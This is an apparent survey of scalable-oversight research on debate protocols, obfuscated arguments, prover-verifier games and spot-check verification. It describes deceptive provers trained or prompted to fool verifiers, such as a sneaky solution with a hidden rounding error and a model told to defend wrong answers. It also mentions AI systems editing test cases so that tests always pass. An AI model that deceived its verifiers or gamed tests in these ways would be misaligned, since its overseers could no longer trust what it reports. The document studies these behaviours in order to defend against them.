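A false accusation of forgery can be as easy to make up as a forged document. A debater who is losing to a genuine laboratory report can say that it is fake. If the judge believes every accusation, the debater can discredit any genuine evidence, but if she ignores them all, she will accept forgeries even when a debater correctly identifies them. She can learn from accusations only if she can check them, which depends on how she authenticates documents.

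Even when the judge can check exhibits for forgery, a debater who is about to lose risks nothing by falsely accusing his opponent of forging one. If the check wrongly condemns 10% of genuine exhibits, a false accusation gives him a 10% chance of winning. To deter him, the judge has to penalize him by at least a ninth of the value of winning each time the check clears the exhibit.

A penalty this small for failed accusations would not discourage well-founded ones. Suppose the penalty is a fifth of the value of winning, the check catches 90% of forgeries and wrongly flags 10% of genuine exhibits, and a debater thinks there is a 30% chance that his opponent's exhibit is forged. The check will flag the exhibit 34% of the time, so he gains about a fifth of the value of winning on average by accusing, and he will still do it. If he is certain that the exhibit is genuine, accusing loses him 8% of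 that value on average, so he does better to stay silent.

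## Whether refuting a false argument is cheaper than making one

The third step of the argument against debate is that debate relies on lies being hard to produce. Irving and colleagues did rely on something like this in 2018, when their central claim was that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Taken literally, the claim fails if lying takes no effort, because refuting a lie can't take less than no effort. The mathematics behind the claim assumes less. It lets the liar say anything without effort, but it needs an honest opponent with the resources to find the flaw.

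### A false count of the primes

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the task of counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice says there are 78,499 primes below one million, when there are 78,498. The lie takes her no effort, and a judge working by hand could not count the primes to check it.

Bob disputes Alice's total of 78,499, so she has to say how many of the primes are below 500,000 and how many are above. The true figures are 41,538 and 36,960, which add up to 78,498. Alice's must add up to 78,499, so at least one of them is false. If she gives 36,961 for the upper half, Bob disputes that figure, and she has to split the upper half in the same way.

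Each round halves the range and leaves Alice with a false figure to defend. After 20 rounds she is making a false claim about a single number, for example that it is prime, and the judge can test that number. Until then the judge has only had to check some additions. Alice's best strategy is therefore to give the right total at the start. For a range of 2¹⁰⁰ numbers (2¹⁰⁰ is a 31-digit number), the debate takes 100 rounds.

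Bob has a much harder job than the judge, because he has to know which half is false. With the fastest counting method that Irving and colleagues cite, the number of steps grows roughly with the square root of the range, so 2¹⁰⁰ numbers would take about a million billion steps. Refuting this lie is far more work than telling it, but the debate still works if Bob can do the counting.

### Unlimited liars and unlimited critics

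The PSPACE result generalises this example. Suppose the judge is a fast computer program that reads the question and the debaters' statements, then says yes or no. If Alice makes one statement and nobody replies, the judge can settle any question where "yes" has a short proof that is easy to check. Theorists call this class of questions NP. If Bob can reply, Alice can reply to him, and so on, then Alice can force a "yes" exactly when:

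there is a statement *x*₁ such that for every reply *x*₂ there is a statement *x*₃ such that … the judge says yes

Adding rounds lets the same judge settle questions from higher and higher classes, up to PSPACE.

The words "for every reply" cover anything the other side could possibly say. The theorem therefore assumes that a liar can fabricate without limit and has unlimited computing power, so AI that makes lying easier adds nothing. The third premise is wrong as a description of the theory. But the theorem also assumes that the honest debater has unlimited computing power, which no real system has. Irving and colleagues call their complexity results analogies and do not expect practical systems to handle all of PSPACE.

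A judge can settle a debate by reading very little of it. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits the judge has to read. Suppose a computation has a million logical steps. Alice writes down the result of every step, and Bob names one that he says is wrong. The judge reads the 20 bits that identify the step, then its one-bit result and two one-bit inputs, 23 bits in total. The paper proves that for any question debate can settle efficiently, the amount the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. But the proof again assumes all-powerful debaters.

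### Flaws that nobody can find

Debates between people at OpenAI in 2019 showed limits to the assumption that refuting a false argument is easier than making one. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes these debates over physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble inside it melts. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. In free-form debates, dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended not to understand them and steered the discussion away from their weak points.

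The researchers responded with stricter rules. They limited each argument to two to four claims and 250 characters, and required the next round to focus on one disputed point. A debater could also question a copy of the opponent that didn't know how the debate had continued, which kept the opponent from changing the meaning of an ambiguous statement later. In debates between people, a teammate stood in for the copy. These rules made evasion harder, but dishonest debaters could still win by making an argument too big for anyone to check.

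Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, use the term "obfuscated argument" for a false argument whose flaw neither debater can locate with reasonable effort, even if both know that there is one. Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, so it must have smaller factors, but Alice claims that it has none. She picks a number *X* of suitable size and states that no prime factor is smaller than *X* and that none is larger. Bob knows that at least one of these statements is false, but he can't tell which without learning something about the factors, which are extremely hard to find. If Alice splits the range further, he has the same problem in every round.

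Alice needs only two sentences for this, so making sentences expensive to produce again would not help Bob. His difficulty is the refutation cost.

Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would fool a judge, because Bob could explain that testing whether a number is prime is much easier than finding its factors. They were more worried about the physics debates, where they could build obfuscated arguments that looked just like honest ones. To build one, a debater picks a sub-claim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if their answer is wrong. The debater asserts the sub-claim, uses it to support the answer, and repeats the process. After many repetitions, either the answer is right or the argument contains many false statements that support it and that nobody has identified.

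Honest arguments can be just as long as obfuscated ones. Barnes and Christiano mapped out two honest arguments and had about 30 steps in each before they were halfway through. Whether the argument is honest or obfuscated, the judge hears one side say that every step is very probably right and the other say that there must be a mistake somewhere. If she trusts any argument in which Bob can't find the flaw, obfuscated false arguments will win, but if she sides with Bob whenever he says there must be a flaw, he can defeat every long, true argument.

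Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if random checks could reveal that it is wrong. The argument must either be small enough for such checks to find a single flaw, or robust enough that only many flaws would make it wrong. They also believe that neither kind of argument can justify many important decisions. An expert may be right to feel 90% sure of an answer but unable to write an argument for it that a layperson could check step by step.

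### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids obfuscation by making Alice write out her entire argument in steps that a person could check. Bob goes through the argument and points to a step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The source of the judge's final answers, which theorists call the oracle, may be a person's judgment, a document lookup or a measurement.

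If the argument has *T* steps, the honest debater needs a number of steps roughly proportional to *T* log *T*, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The judge consults the oracle a fixed number of times, however long the argument is. Bob can refute a false argument with this much computation because he can see every step and only has to compare each with what he would have written.

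People don't always agree, so a second version of the protocol allows their answers to vary. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of an AI that reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out a study because she considers its methods clearly flawed, and estimates that three-quarters of human raters would agree. If Bob objects, the question goes to a group of raters. Alice wins if the share who agree with her is close enough to three-quarters. Otherwise, Bob wins.

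Small errors in many judgments can add up, so a review that depends on 1,000 judgments might reach a different conclusion if each one shifted by a tenth of a percentage point. For this version, Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore also assume a limit, *K*, on this effect. If no judgment's probability shifts by more than some amount, the conclusion's probability shifts by less than *K* times that amount. The protocol is most useful when *K* is small, because the number of human judgments it needs grows with the square of *K*.

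The main limitation is that Alice must be able to write out an argument that people can check in full. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why this may be impractical. An AI may answer a question quickly using rules of thumb learned from its training data, while an argument a person could follow might be as long as that data.

Debating in two stages could shorten what a debater has to write. Suppose an AI's argument has 1,000 steps, and justifying each one to a person takes 1,000 smaller steps, so the full argument has a million. If Bob first picks one of the AI's steps and Alice then justifies only that one, she writes 2,000 steps instead of a million. But then Bob has to know which of the first 1,000 steps is false, and obfuscation is possible again.

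One proposed remedy has Bob test whether Alice can do what she claims. In the factoring example, he could multiply two large primes and show the product to a fresh copy of Alice. If the copy said that the number had no factor in a range that contained one of his primes, he could prove the copy wrong. The same post shows that this test fails for some problems, for which nobody can efficiently make up a realistic puzzle along with its solution. A commenter adds that the copy could answer "I don't know".

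### Making Alice find the error

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* keeps the shorter, staged debate, but Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice divides her claim into sub-claims, and Bob estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a sub-claim whose estimate she thinks is wrong and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues on that sub-claim, and her reward depends on the size of the error she identifies.

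A flaw that nobody can locate no longer helps Alice. Suppose her argument has 100 sub-claims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 99% chance of being true. The one she picks is almost certainly true, so his estimate is off by only one percentage point and her reward is very small. If she hides another flaw among 100 smaller claims in the next round, his estimate there can be off by only a hundredth of a percentage point.

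The paper proves completeness and soundness under certain conditions. An honest Alice who can answer all her sub-claims correctly comes out ahead on average, whatever Bob does, as long as her argument is stable. For any dishonest Alice, there is a Bob who keeps her gains small on average across questions. He may need more computing power than she does, but not vastly more if each claim has few sub-claims. The bound on his computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims, which comes to 512 for three sub-claims and about a billion for ten.

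The proof shows that such a Bob exists, but its construction requires the correct answers, so nobody can use it to build him. Experiments are needed to determine whether training can find him.

An argument is stable if small errors about its sub-claims can't have a large effect on its conclusion. It is *ρ*-stable if, when each sub-claim's answer has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most *ρ* × *ε*. If a claim needs all 100 of its sub-claims to be true, *ρ* is 100. If it needs only a majority and two-thirds are true, *ρ* is about 4.

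A dishonest Bob could exploit an unstable argument. Suppose Alice's claim is true and depends on all 100 of its sub-claims being true, but Bob gives it only a 10% chance. He can defend this by claiming a 90% chance that exactly one sub-claim is false, equally likely to be any of them. By his estimate, each sub-claim then has a 99.1% chance of being true, so Alice can show an error of only 0.9 percentage points on any one of them. If the claim instead needed only a two-thirds majority of the sub-claims to be true, Bob would have to be wrong by more than 22 points about at least one of them to defend the same 10%.

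The first published version of the theorem defined stability incorrectly. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the mistake, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026. Under the corrected theorem, the protocol is still safe when an argument is unstable, but less useful, because it rejects unstable arguments even if they are true.

### Catching a lie with a random choice

A simpler protocol from Li and colleagues handles the same kind of problem. Alice again divides her claim into sub-claims, but she now says which are true and which are false. If Bob shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in them, she loses. Otherwise, he picks one at random, and the debate continues on that sub-claim.

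In their example, Alice says that a statistical assumption is justified because most of the relevant papers are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and she says that 66 of them, two-thirds, support the assumption. If most of the papers don't support it, at most 49 do, so she is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Bob can then pick one of the 66 at random, without knowing which ones she has misrepresented, and have at least a 17 in 66 chance, just over 1/4, of finding a false sub-claim.

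A judge may also be unable to decide whether one paper is correct, so Alice has to divide that claim too. Suppose there are three levels, each with 99 sub-claims and a two-thirds majority. Bob has at least a 1/4 chance of staying on a false claim at each level, so his chance of exposing a lie at the end is at least (1/4)³, or 1/64. If *n* runs are independent, the chance of exposing Alice at least once is at least 1 − (63/64)ⁿ, which reaches 99% after about 290 runs. The judge answers one question per run, whereas checking the whole argument would mean checking 99³, or 970,299, final claims.

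The number of runs Bob needs depends on the margin and the number of levels, but hardly at all on the number of papers. With 999 papers at each level, 290 runs would still be enough, even though there would be almost a billion final claims. Adding levels increases the number of runs more. With six levels of 99 papers, Bob would need about 19,000 runs, although the full argument would have 941 billion final claims.

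Training might need only one run per question if the penalty for an exposed lie were large enough. By the earlier penalty formula, a 1/64 chance of detection deters a liar if the penalty is at least 63 times the value of winning.

#### Why a bare majority is not allowed

Suppose Alice says that 50 of the 99 papers support her. One false sub-claim among the 50 would overturn the conclusion, but a random pick might have only a 2% chance of finding it. With three such levels, the chance per run could be as low as 1 in 125,000. The protocol prevents this by limiting sensitivity.

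| Papers that Alice says support the claim, out of 99 | Fewest she must be wrong about if the claim is false | Chance that a random pick finds one | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 9.2 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 2.0 |

The measure is called fractional block sensitivity, and it also works when some sub-claims matter more than others. Bob gives each sub-claim a weight so that any set of errors that would change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. He chooses the weights with the smallest possible sum, and that sum is the sensitivity, *ρ*. He then picks a sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight, which gives him at least a 1/*ρ* chance of picking an error if the conclusion is false. For the 66 papers, each weight is 1/17, so *ρ* is 66/17, or about 3.9.

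With a limit of 4, Alice can rely on the 66 papers but not on the 50. She also can't use her obfuscated argument about RSA-2048. If she divides the possible factors into 100 ranges and says that none contains a factor, her conclusion depends on all 100 answers, so its sensitivity is 100, and Bob wins by pointing this out.

The guarantee is stronger than that of prover-estimator debate because it applies to each question separately and Bob can follow the same method whatever Alice does. But an honest Alice must be able to answer every sub-claim correctly and divide the claim in a way that stays within the limit. If 50 of the 99 papers do support her, she loses despite being right, unless she can find another argument. The protocol also relies heavily on the oracle. If the judge wrongly rejected 1% of true final claims, an honest Alice would lose at least one of 290 runs about 95% of the time.

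### A limit that no protocol of this kind can beat

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it learns about human judgment only by asking for answers. The final claims in an argument could all be true, or just enough of them could be false to overturn the conclusion. These two cases look the same until someone asks about one of the false claims.

If an argument has *d* levels and every step has a sensitivity of at least *ρ*, the false claims can be placed so that asking *m* questions finds one with a probability of at most *m*/*ρ*ᵈ. With a sensitivity of 4 and three levels, being right 99% of the time in both worlds takes at least 63 questions. The protocol uses 290, which is less than five times that minimum. If the conclusion depends on all 99 sub-claims at every level, the minimum rises to about 951,000 questions, or nearly one for every final claim.

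This limit counts both the questions Bob answers himself by predicting human judgment and the questions that go to the judge. Doubly-efficient debate needs very few answers from the judge, but Bob still has to read the whole argument.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, question whether robust arguments need an opponent. They object that debate assumes two equally capable AIs, one of which is truthful. Their method uses a single untrusted AI and a verifier that makes spot checks. In its most efficient version, the number of checks scales inversely with the share of the oracle's answers that could be wrong without changing the conclusion, so verifying a conclusion that tolerates errors in 1% of the answers would take about ten times as many checks as verifying one that tolerates 10%. They cite a proof that no such method works for every computation, because some results depend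 on every answer.

Li and colleagues' Bob is also a weak opponent. He needs to understand how the argument fits together, but then he picks at random. The protection comes mostly from requiring Alice to make an argument that can be false only if it contains many errors.

Some arguments can be made less sensitive. Chen and colleagues suggest asking several people the same question, or rewording it, and taking the majority answer. Mathematical proofs usually fail if any step is wrong, but *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests verifying them with a proof checker such as Lean and using debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. The limit also might not apply if human judgment had a known structure that a protocol could exploit. Li and colleagues doubt that existing mathematical methods could be adapted for this, since someone would essentially have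 to "read the code" behind human judgment.

### Flooding the debate with false points

A debater that can write with almost no effort may also try to win by making many claims. The most persuasive chatbots in the British experiments made more claims, both true and false. Whether this would work in a debate depends on how the conclusion relies on those claims.

| What the conclusion needs | Fewest false points if the conclusion is false | Chance that one random check finds a false point |
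|---|---|---|
| All 99 points | 1 | 1% |
| Most of the 99, with 66 said to be true | 17 of the 66 | 26% |
| Any one of the 99 | All 99 | 100% |

If the conclusion needs every point, Alice makes a mistake by adding false ones, because Bob only has to refute one and each addition gives him another target. Irving and colleagues contrast this with human debate competitions, where a team is penalised for leaving any of its opponents' arguments unanswered. Alice does better to add true points. One false point among 99 true ones is hard to find by random checks, and if Bob can't identify it either, the argument is obfuscated. A limit on sensitivity would rule out such arguments.

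If any one point is enough to establish the conclusion, flooding is dangerous in an ordinary debate. Alice can abandon each point that Bob refutes and move on to the next, so he may have to refute all 99. Irving and colleagues prevent this with a rule that a debater who switches arguments loses. In their holiday example, if Alice switched from Alaska to Hawaii after Bob proposed Bali, she would lose, because Bali was a good enough answer to Alaska. Li and colleagues' protocol has a similar effect, because Alice must say in advance which points are true. If she says all 99 are true and the conclusion is false, then all 99 are false, and Bob can expose her by picking any of them.

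Someone who denies such a claim has to be right about all 99 points, so a random check may again have only a 1% chance of finding their mistake.

If the conclusion depends on most of the points being true, adding more points makes little difference. Whether Alice offers 99 papers or 9,900, if she says that two-thirds support a false conclusion, she has to be wrong about roughly a quarter of that two-thirds. When the points vary in strength, Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each. Bob can then attack a weak point only if Alice has overstated it.

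All of this requires a judge who follows the rules. Irving and colleagues worry that if Alice makes one moving point and one misleading one, and Bob exposes the misleading one, a human judge may still believe the moving one. The count of papers is also reliable only if Alice can't add to it. If 40 of 99 real papers support her and she plants 80 forgeries that do too, 120 of 179 papers, or 67%, will support her. A judge who looks one up will find in it exactly what she claimed.

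## Prover-verifier games, where lying is assumed to be free

Unlike a debate, a prover-verifier game has no opponent to look for the flaw in a false argument, so the verifier has only her own checks to rely on. These games descend from interactive proofs, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in 1985. The theory of interactive proofs assumes a prover who can tell any lie and has unlimited computing power, so its guarantees don't depend on lies being hard to produce.

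### Two diagrams and a hidden coin

Suppose a water company has two diagrams of pipe networks, with numbered points for junctions and lines for pipes. A prover claims that the networks have different structures, meaning that no renumbering of the junctions would turn one diagram into the other. Even 20 junctions allow about 2.4 billion billion renumberings, so the verifier can't try them all. An essay on how the networks differ wouldn't help her, because the prover could write an equally convincing one about two networks with the same structure.

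She can test him instead. *Some Facets of Complexity Theory and Cryptography* presents the method, which Oded Goldreich, Micali and Avi Wigderson devised:

1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the diagrams.
2. She renumbers its junctions at random and shows the prover the result.
3. He says which diagram she started from.
4. She rejects his claim if he is wrong.

If the networks differ, the new diagram matches only one of the originals, and a prover who can compare them is always right. If they are the same, as *Is Quantum Mechanics Falsifiable?* (2012) explains, a random renumbering of one looks exactly like a random renumbering of the other. The new diagram then contains no information about the coin, so the prover can only guess and is right half the time.

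Each repetition with a new coin toss halves a liar's chance of passing the test, so the chance of passing *k* repetitions is 1/2ᵏ. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) uses a version of this test with language-model agents as provers. In that version, a false claim passes with probability at most 1/2²⁴, about 1 in 17 million, whatever the prover does.

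This calculation doesn't depend on how hard it is to lie. The verifier is safe because the prover doesn't know the result of the coin toss when he answers. If he could see the coin, he would pass every round even if the networks were identical.

*State of the Art Report* (2023), a survey of verified computation, notes that Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that every problem in PSPACE has an interactive proof. One untrusted prover can therefore settle the same class of problems as two all-powerful debaters. But Shamir's method needs a full mathematical description of the computation, which nobody has when some steps are human judgments.

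### Proofs that need forgery to be hard

Cryptographers also use a weaker kind of proof, called an argument, which is sound only against provers with limited computing power. Its soundness therefore depends on how much computation it takes to produce a convincing false proof.

Suppose a prover has a table of a million answers and the verifier wants to check a few of them. If she told him which ones before he committed to the table, he could prepare only those. So he first sends her a short fingerprint of the whole table, computed with a hash function. She then picks entries at random, and he reveals them with the data she needs to check them against the fingerprint. To change his answers after seeing her choices, he would need two different tables with the same fingerprint.

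Such tables exist, because there are more possible tables than fingerprints, but they are extremely hard to find. For a well-designed hash function with 256-bit fingerprints, a general search takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts. At a billion billion attempts per second, that would take roughly ten trillion years.

Being a better writer doesn't reduce the computation a forger must do, as it would reduce the effort of writing a plausible laboratory report. The verifier can also increase that computation whenever she likes by lengthening the fingerprint. Two more bits double the forger's work and add almost nothing to the honest prover's. If computing became a thousand times cheaper, 20 more bits would restore the original protection.

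The danger is that a person or an AI system might find a faster attack that makes forgery feasible. Fluent writing would not help them find one, but nobody has proved that practical hash functions are hard to break.

### When the verifier has to learn what to check

Nobody has a ready-made protocol for most questions people ask language models, so researchers have tried to train verifiers to develop their own checks.

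In 2021, *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* tested this with small images of red and blue squares, each containing a plus sign in one of the two colours. The prover always tried to convince the verifier that the plus was blue. The verifier could examine only part of the image, so it relied on the prover to show it where to look.

The prover learned to send the location of a blue plus when there was one, and otherwise the location of whatever most resembled one. The verifier learned to check that location and reject the lookalikes. The researchers then froze the verifier, kept training the prover against it, and separately used a search algorithm to find the most persuasive messages. On their measure of resistance to false claims, where 1 is perfect, the verifier scored 1.0 against the retrained prover and 0.99 against the messages found by search. A verifier that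 had trained with a fully cooperative prover scored zero on both.

The paper also proves that the order of play matters. If the prover fixes its strategy first and the verifier adapts to it, the prover does best by sending messages that reveal nothing, since any link between its messages and the truth would help the verifier catch its lies. This failure is a pooling equilibrium, which the researchers call "flood-the-zone". If the verifier commits to its rule before either side sees the question, every equilibrium is complete and sound, provided the verifier has a complete and sound rule available.

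#### Checking grade-school mathematics

When Kirchner and colleagues trained a language model only to get the right answers to grade-school math problems, its solutions became hard for people to check and eventually almost unintelligible.

In one prover-verifier game, the helpful prover became more accurate over successive rounds while its solutions stayed readable. The researchers tested readability on 75 people, who had 45 seconds to judge each solution. By the end, people could check the helpful prover's solutions about as well as those of the original model, which was much less accurate. But the helpful prover was less accurate than a model trained only to be correct, a gap the researchers call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* reports accuracy of about 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the model trained only to be correct.

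The sneaky prover's mistakes became harder to spot. In an example from a late round, two flatmates need to paint 1,150 square feet, and a gallon of paint covers 400. The sneaky solution divides 1,150 by 400, gets 3.25 and rounds up to four gallons. The correct result is 2.875, so they need only three. The rest of the solution is sensible, and the verifier gave it a high score. In a small pilot study, people were also worse at judging sneaky solutions from later rounds, but they saw the rounds in order over a month, so tiredness or practice may have affected the results.

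Kirchner and colleagues measured a verifier's robustness by how many training steps a new sneaky prover needed to learn to fool it. Verifiers built with a thousandth of the prover's computing power remained vulnerable to some attacks until the fifth and last round. Those built with a hundredth withstood every attack after the first round, but the researchers stopped each attack after 8,000 steps.

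The number of training steps is a measure of the effort that fabrication takes. The coin-toss test limits a liar's success however long he prepares, but these results show only how long certain liars had to search. If training became ten times cheaper, an attacker with the same budget could search for ten times as long.

A larger verifier isn't always safer. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds, perhaps because the prover could more easily predict its mistakes. But a verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power was too weak to train the prover well.

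A learned verifier may also rely on the wrong features. In early rounds, a very small model could tell helpful and sneaky solutions apart almost perfectly, which suggests that they differed in style. A verifier that relied on style would seem accurate until the sneaky prover learned to imitate the helpful solutions' style. By the last round, the small model did little better than chance.

#### Later versions of the game

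*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) extended the framework to verifiers that question one or more provers, and tested it on a simple graph problem and on checking computer code. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* avoided almost all of the loss of accuracy by using a separate solver. The solver was right on 57.0% of 1,024 test problems, and the written-up answers were right on 56.9%. A single prover in the ordinary game was right on 22.3%, though this may be partly because it couldn't reason before writing its proof. The researchers did not test whether people found the proofs easier to check.

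Both the original mathematics experiment and this later version used the correct answers in training. Kirchner and colleagues expect their method to be less useful where correct answers are too hard or expensive to collect. They hope that what the models learn on easier questions will carry over to those cases, as it would need to for supervising advanced AI.

### Spot checks on human judgment

Proofs can also include human judgments when no verifier is trained. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen and colleagues propose spot checks that make this possible for robust tasks. A task is *ε*-robust if its result stays the same when up to a fraction *ε* of the oracle's answers change.

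Their most efficient method for robust tasks uses the kind of fingerprint described above:

1. The prover records every question it would ask the oracle, along with the answers, and sends a fingerprint of the record.
2. It gives a cryptographic argument that a record with this fingerprint leads to the claimed result.
3. The verifier chooses entries at random, and the prover reveals them.
4. The verifier puts those questions to the oracle and compares the answers.

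If the result is false, more than a fraction *ε* of the recorded answers must also be false, so the chance that *k* random checks miss them all is less than (1 − *ε*)ᵏ. For a 99% chance of catching a false result, the verifier needs 44 checks if *ε* is 10% and 459 if it is 1%, however long the record is. This holds no matter how many answers the prover invents, because it has to commit to them before it knows which ones the verifier will check. Chen and colleagues also give a slower version that is sound even against provers with unlimited computing power.

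Robustness is a hard condition to satisfy. One of their motivating examples is a long legal contract in which every passage has to be correct. If one bad passage among 1,000 makes the contract unacceptable, the prover needs only one false answer to hide it, and 459 checks would miss that answer more than half the time.

Asking five people about each passage and taking the majority answer would protect against scattered human mistakes, but this prover could still hide the bad passage by falsifying three of the 5,000 answers, a smaller share than one in 1,000.

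If the oracle's answers follow a polynomial of low degree, a different method handles tasks that are not robust. Two different straight lines cross at most once, and two different polynomials of degree ten agree at no more than ten points. So a prover that substitutes the wrong polynomial gives wrong values almost everywhere, and one random check is likely to expose it. Databases can be put into this form, but nobody knows whether human judgment has a similar structure.

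The proofs also treat the oracle's answer as correct by definition, so if a passage fools the person who checks it, her mistake counts as the truth.

### A person who makes mistakes

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) allows for a person who makes mistakes while checking. In its example, a conference organiser wants to know whether an AI-written schedule has any conflicts. Before talking to the AI, she lists every requirement, such as that no speaker has two sessions at once. In each round, she picks a requirement at random, asks the AI for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records, ending the review if any check fails.

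Let *q* be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check she carries out correctly, and *c* the lowest chance that she carries it out correctly. Each passed check multiplies the evidence for the claim by:

1 / (1 − *c*(1 − *q*))

The evidence starts at 1. If she accepts the claim only when the evidence reaches 20, her chance of ever accepting a false claim is at most 1 in 20, even if the AI adapts its answers to her questions.

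The guarantee holds even if the AI lies, but it requires reliable values for *q* and *c*. The value of *c* must hold even if the AI presents accurate records confusingly to make her misread them. An average success rate from other people's reviews would not be enough. She also needs the complete list and trustworthy records. She can ask follow-up questions about anything suspicious, but they count as evidence only if they have a known chance of exposing a false claim. Zhang and colleagues suggest mixing such questions with random checks at a rate she sets in advance.

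Guaranteed protection can take many checks. If the schedule has 100 requirements and only one fails, a random check has a 1% chance of picking it. If the organiser has a 90% chance of carrying out each check correctly, she needs 332 passed checks to reduce the chance of missing the conflict to 5%. Going through the whole list twice would take only 200 checks and, if her mistakes were independent, would miss the conflict 1% of the time. If a false claim meant that at least ten of the 100 requirements failed, she would need only 32 random checks.

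Each extra check also gives her another chance to reject a good schedule by mistake. Suppose she carries out 99% of checks correctly and the AI always gives her the right records. She then needs 302 passed checks, and a conflict-free schedule is guaranteed only about a 5% chance of passing them all. The real chance may be higher, because a schedule can still pass a check that she carries out incorrectly.

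Several small checks can be more reliable than one large one. Zhang and colleagues compare multiplying two matrices by hand with running five quick random tests on a proposed product. A wrong product fails each test at least half the time. With the error rates they assume, the five tests would accept a wrong product at most 3.3% of the time, compared with 6.2% for the full multiplication. They have not measured these error rates in people.

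### Exact checks and judgments of plausibility

Some tasks can be checked exactly. A proof checker accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the rules, so if fake proofs became easier to produce, it would just reject more of them. A calculator would reveal the mistake in the paint problem however natural the rest of the solution sounded.

Running a computer program is an exact check too, but only for the inputs the verifier tries. If a program is wrong on 5% of inputs, testing 90 random inputs has a 99% chance of revealing the fault. Random tests would almost certainly miss a fault that only one particular password triggers. The prover must also have no control over the tests. Li and colleagues note that AI systems have edited test cases so that the tests always pass.

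When the verifier instead judges whether an answer seems right, the cost of fabrication matters. Suppose she would accept one in every 1,000 wrong answers, and the prover has a copy of her to practise on. He needs about 1,000 attempts on average to find an answer that fools her. If each attempt costs $1, including the practice run, he spends about $1,000, but at a tenth of a cent per attempt he spends about $1. He can't practise for the coin-toss test this way because the verifier tosses a new coin each time.

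Zhang and colleagues also report experiments in which one language model, the verifier, questioned another about its answer and then decided whether to accept it. The verifiers had no fixed checking procedure, so they relied largely on their own judgment. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, and Humanity's Last Exam, a harder collection of expert questions.

| Prover and verifier | Test | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
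|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | GPQA Diamond | 7 of 47 (15%) | 101 of 151 (67%) |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA Diamond | 2 of 45 (4%) | 83 of 153 (54%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) |
| GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 110 of 298 (37%) | 158 of 215 (73%) |

The counts cover first answers that the verifier accepted without the prover changing them. On the harder test, the answers Haiku accepted were no more likely to be correct than first answers overall (15% compared with 19%, a difference that could be due to chance).

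The provers in those runs were trying to answer correctly. In two other experiments on GPQA Diamond, the researchers gave Sonnet the right answer and told it to defend a wrong one. Haiku accepted 12 of the 198 wrong answers. When the researchers also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and that it should keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 18. Sonnet had only been prompted to lie. Training it against Haiku, as Kirchner and colleagues trained their sneaky provers, might have made its lies more effective.

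Many tasks combine both kinds of check. A proof checker can confirm that a formal theorem is true, but someone still has to judge whether the theorem means the same as the original claim. An organiser can check that a schedule matches her records exactly, but that won't reveal whether a record is false.

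## When the sources themselves are forged

A debate can narrow a long argument to one small claim that the judge looks up, but the document she finds may be a forgery. In 2018, Irving and colleagues required that whatever debaters reveal to the judge "cannot be a lie", and gave the covered coin as a case where debate fails. They were considering questions with more material than a person can read, such as an image with ten billion pixels or the whole internet, where the debaters would show the judge a small region of the image or part of a webpage.

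A region of the image meets the condition if debaters can choose which region to show but can't alter it. Part of a webpage meets it only in the narrow sense that the debater can't change the words on the page. Anyone could have written those words, and AI can now write a thousand such pages in an afternoon.

### A verdict that is true to the record

The proofs about debate include a similar condition because they rely on an oracle, which can be a person, a search engine or a sensor in the model of Brown-Cohen and colleagues. The correct answer to a question *x* is then *M*ᴼ(*x*), the answer that an agreed procedure *M* reaches when the oracle *O* answers the simple questions. Completeness and soundness are both defined in terms of this answer.

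Suppose a forger changes the oracle's answers, so that *O* becomes *O′*. The theorem still holds, but it now guarantees that the verdict matches *M*ᴼ′(*x*). For example, the agreed procedure might be to call a well safe if its last three readings in the county database are below the legal limit. If someone replaces a contaminated well's readings with ones below the limit, the protocol will reliably declare the well safe, and a critic who follows the protocol honestly will agree.

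The critic may not suspect a forgery. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect debaters to predict human answers from what they learned in training, so forged documents in the training data could mislead both the critic and the first debater. Once the system is in use, no person judges the debate, and users trust the first debater's answer unless the critic points out a flaw.

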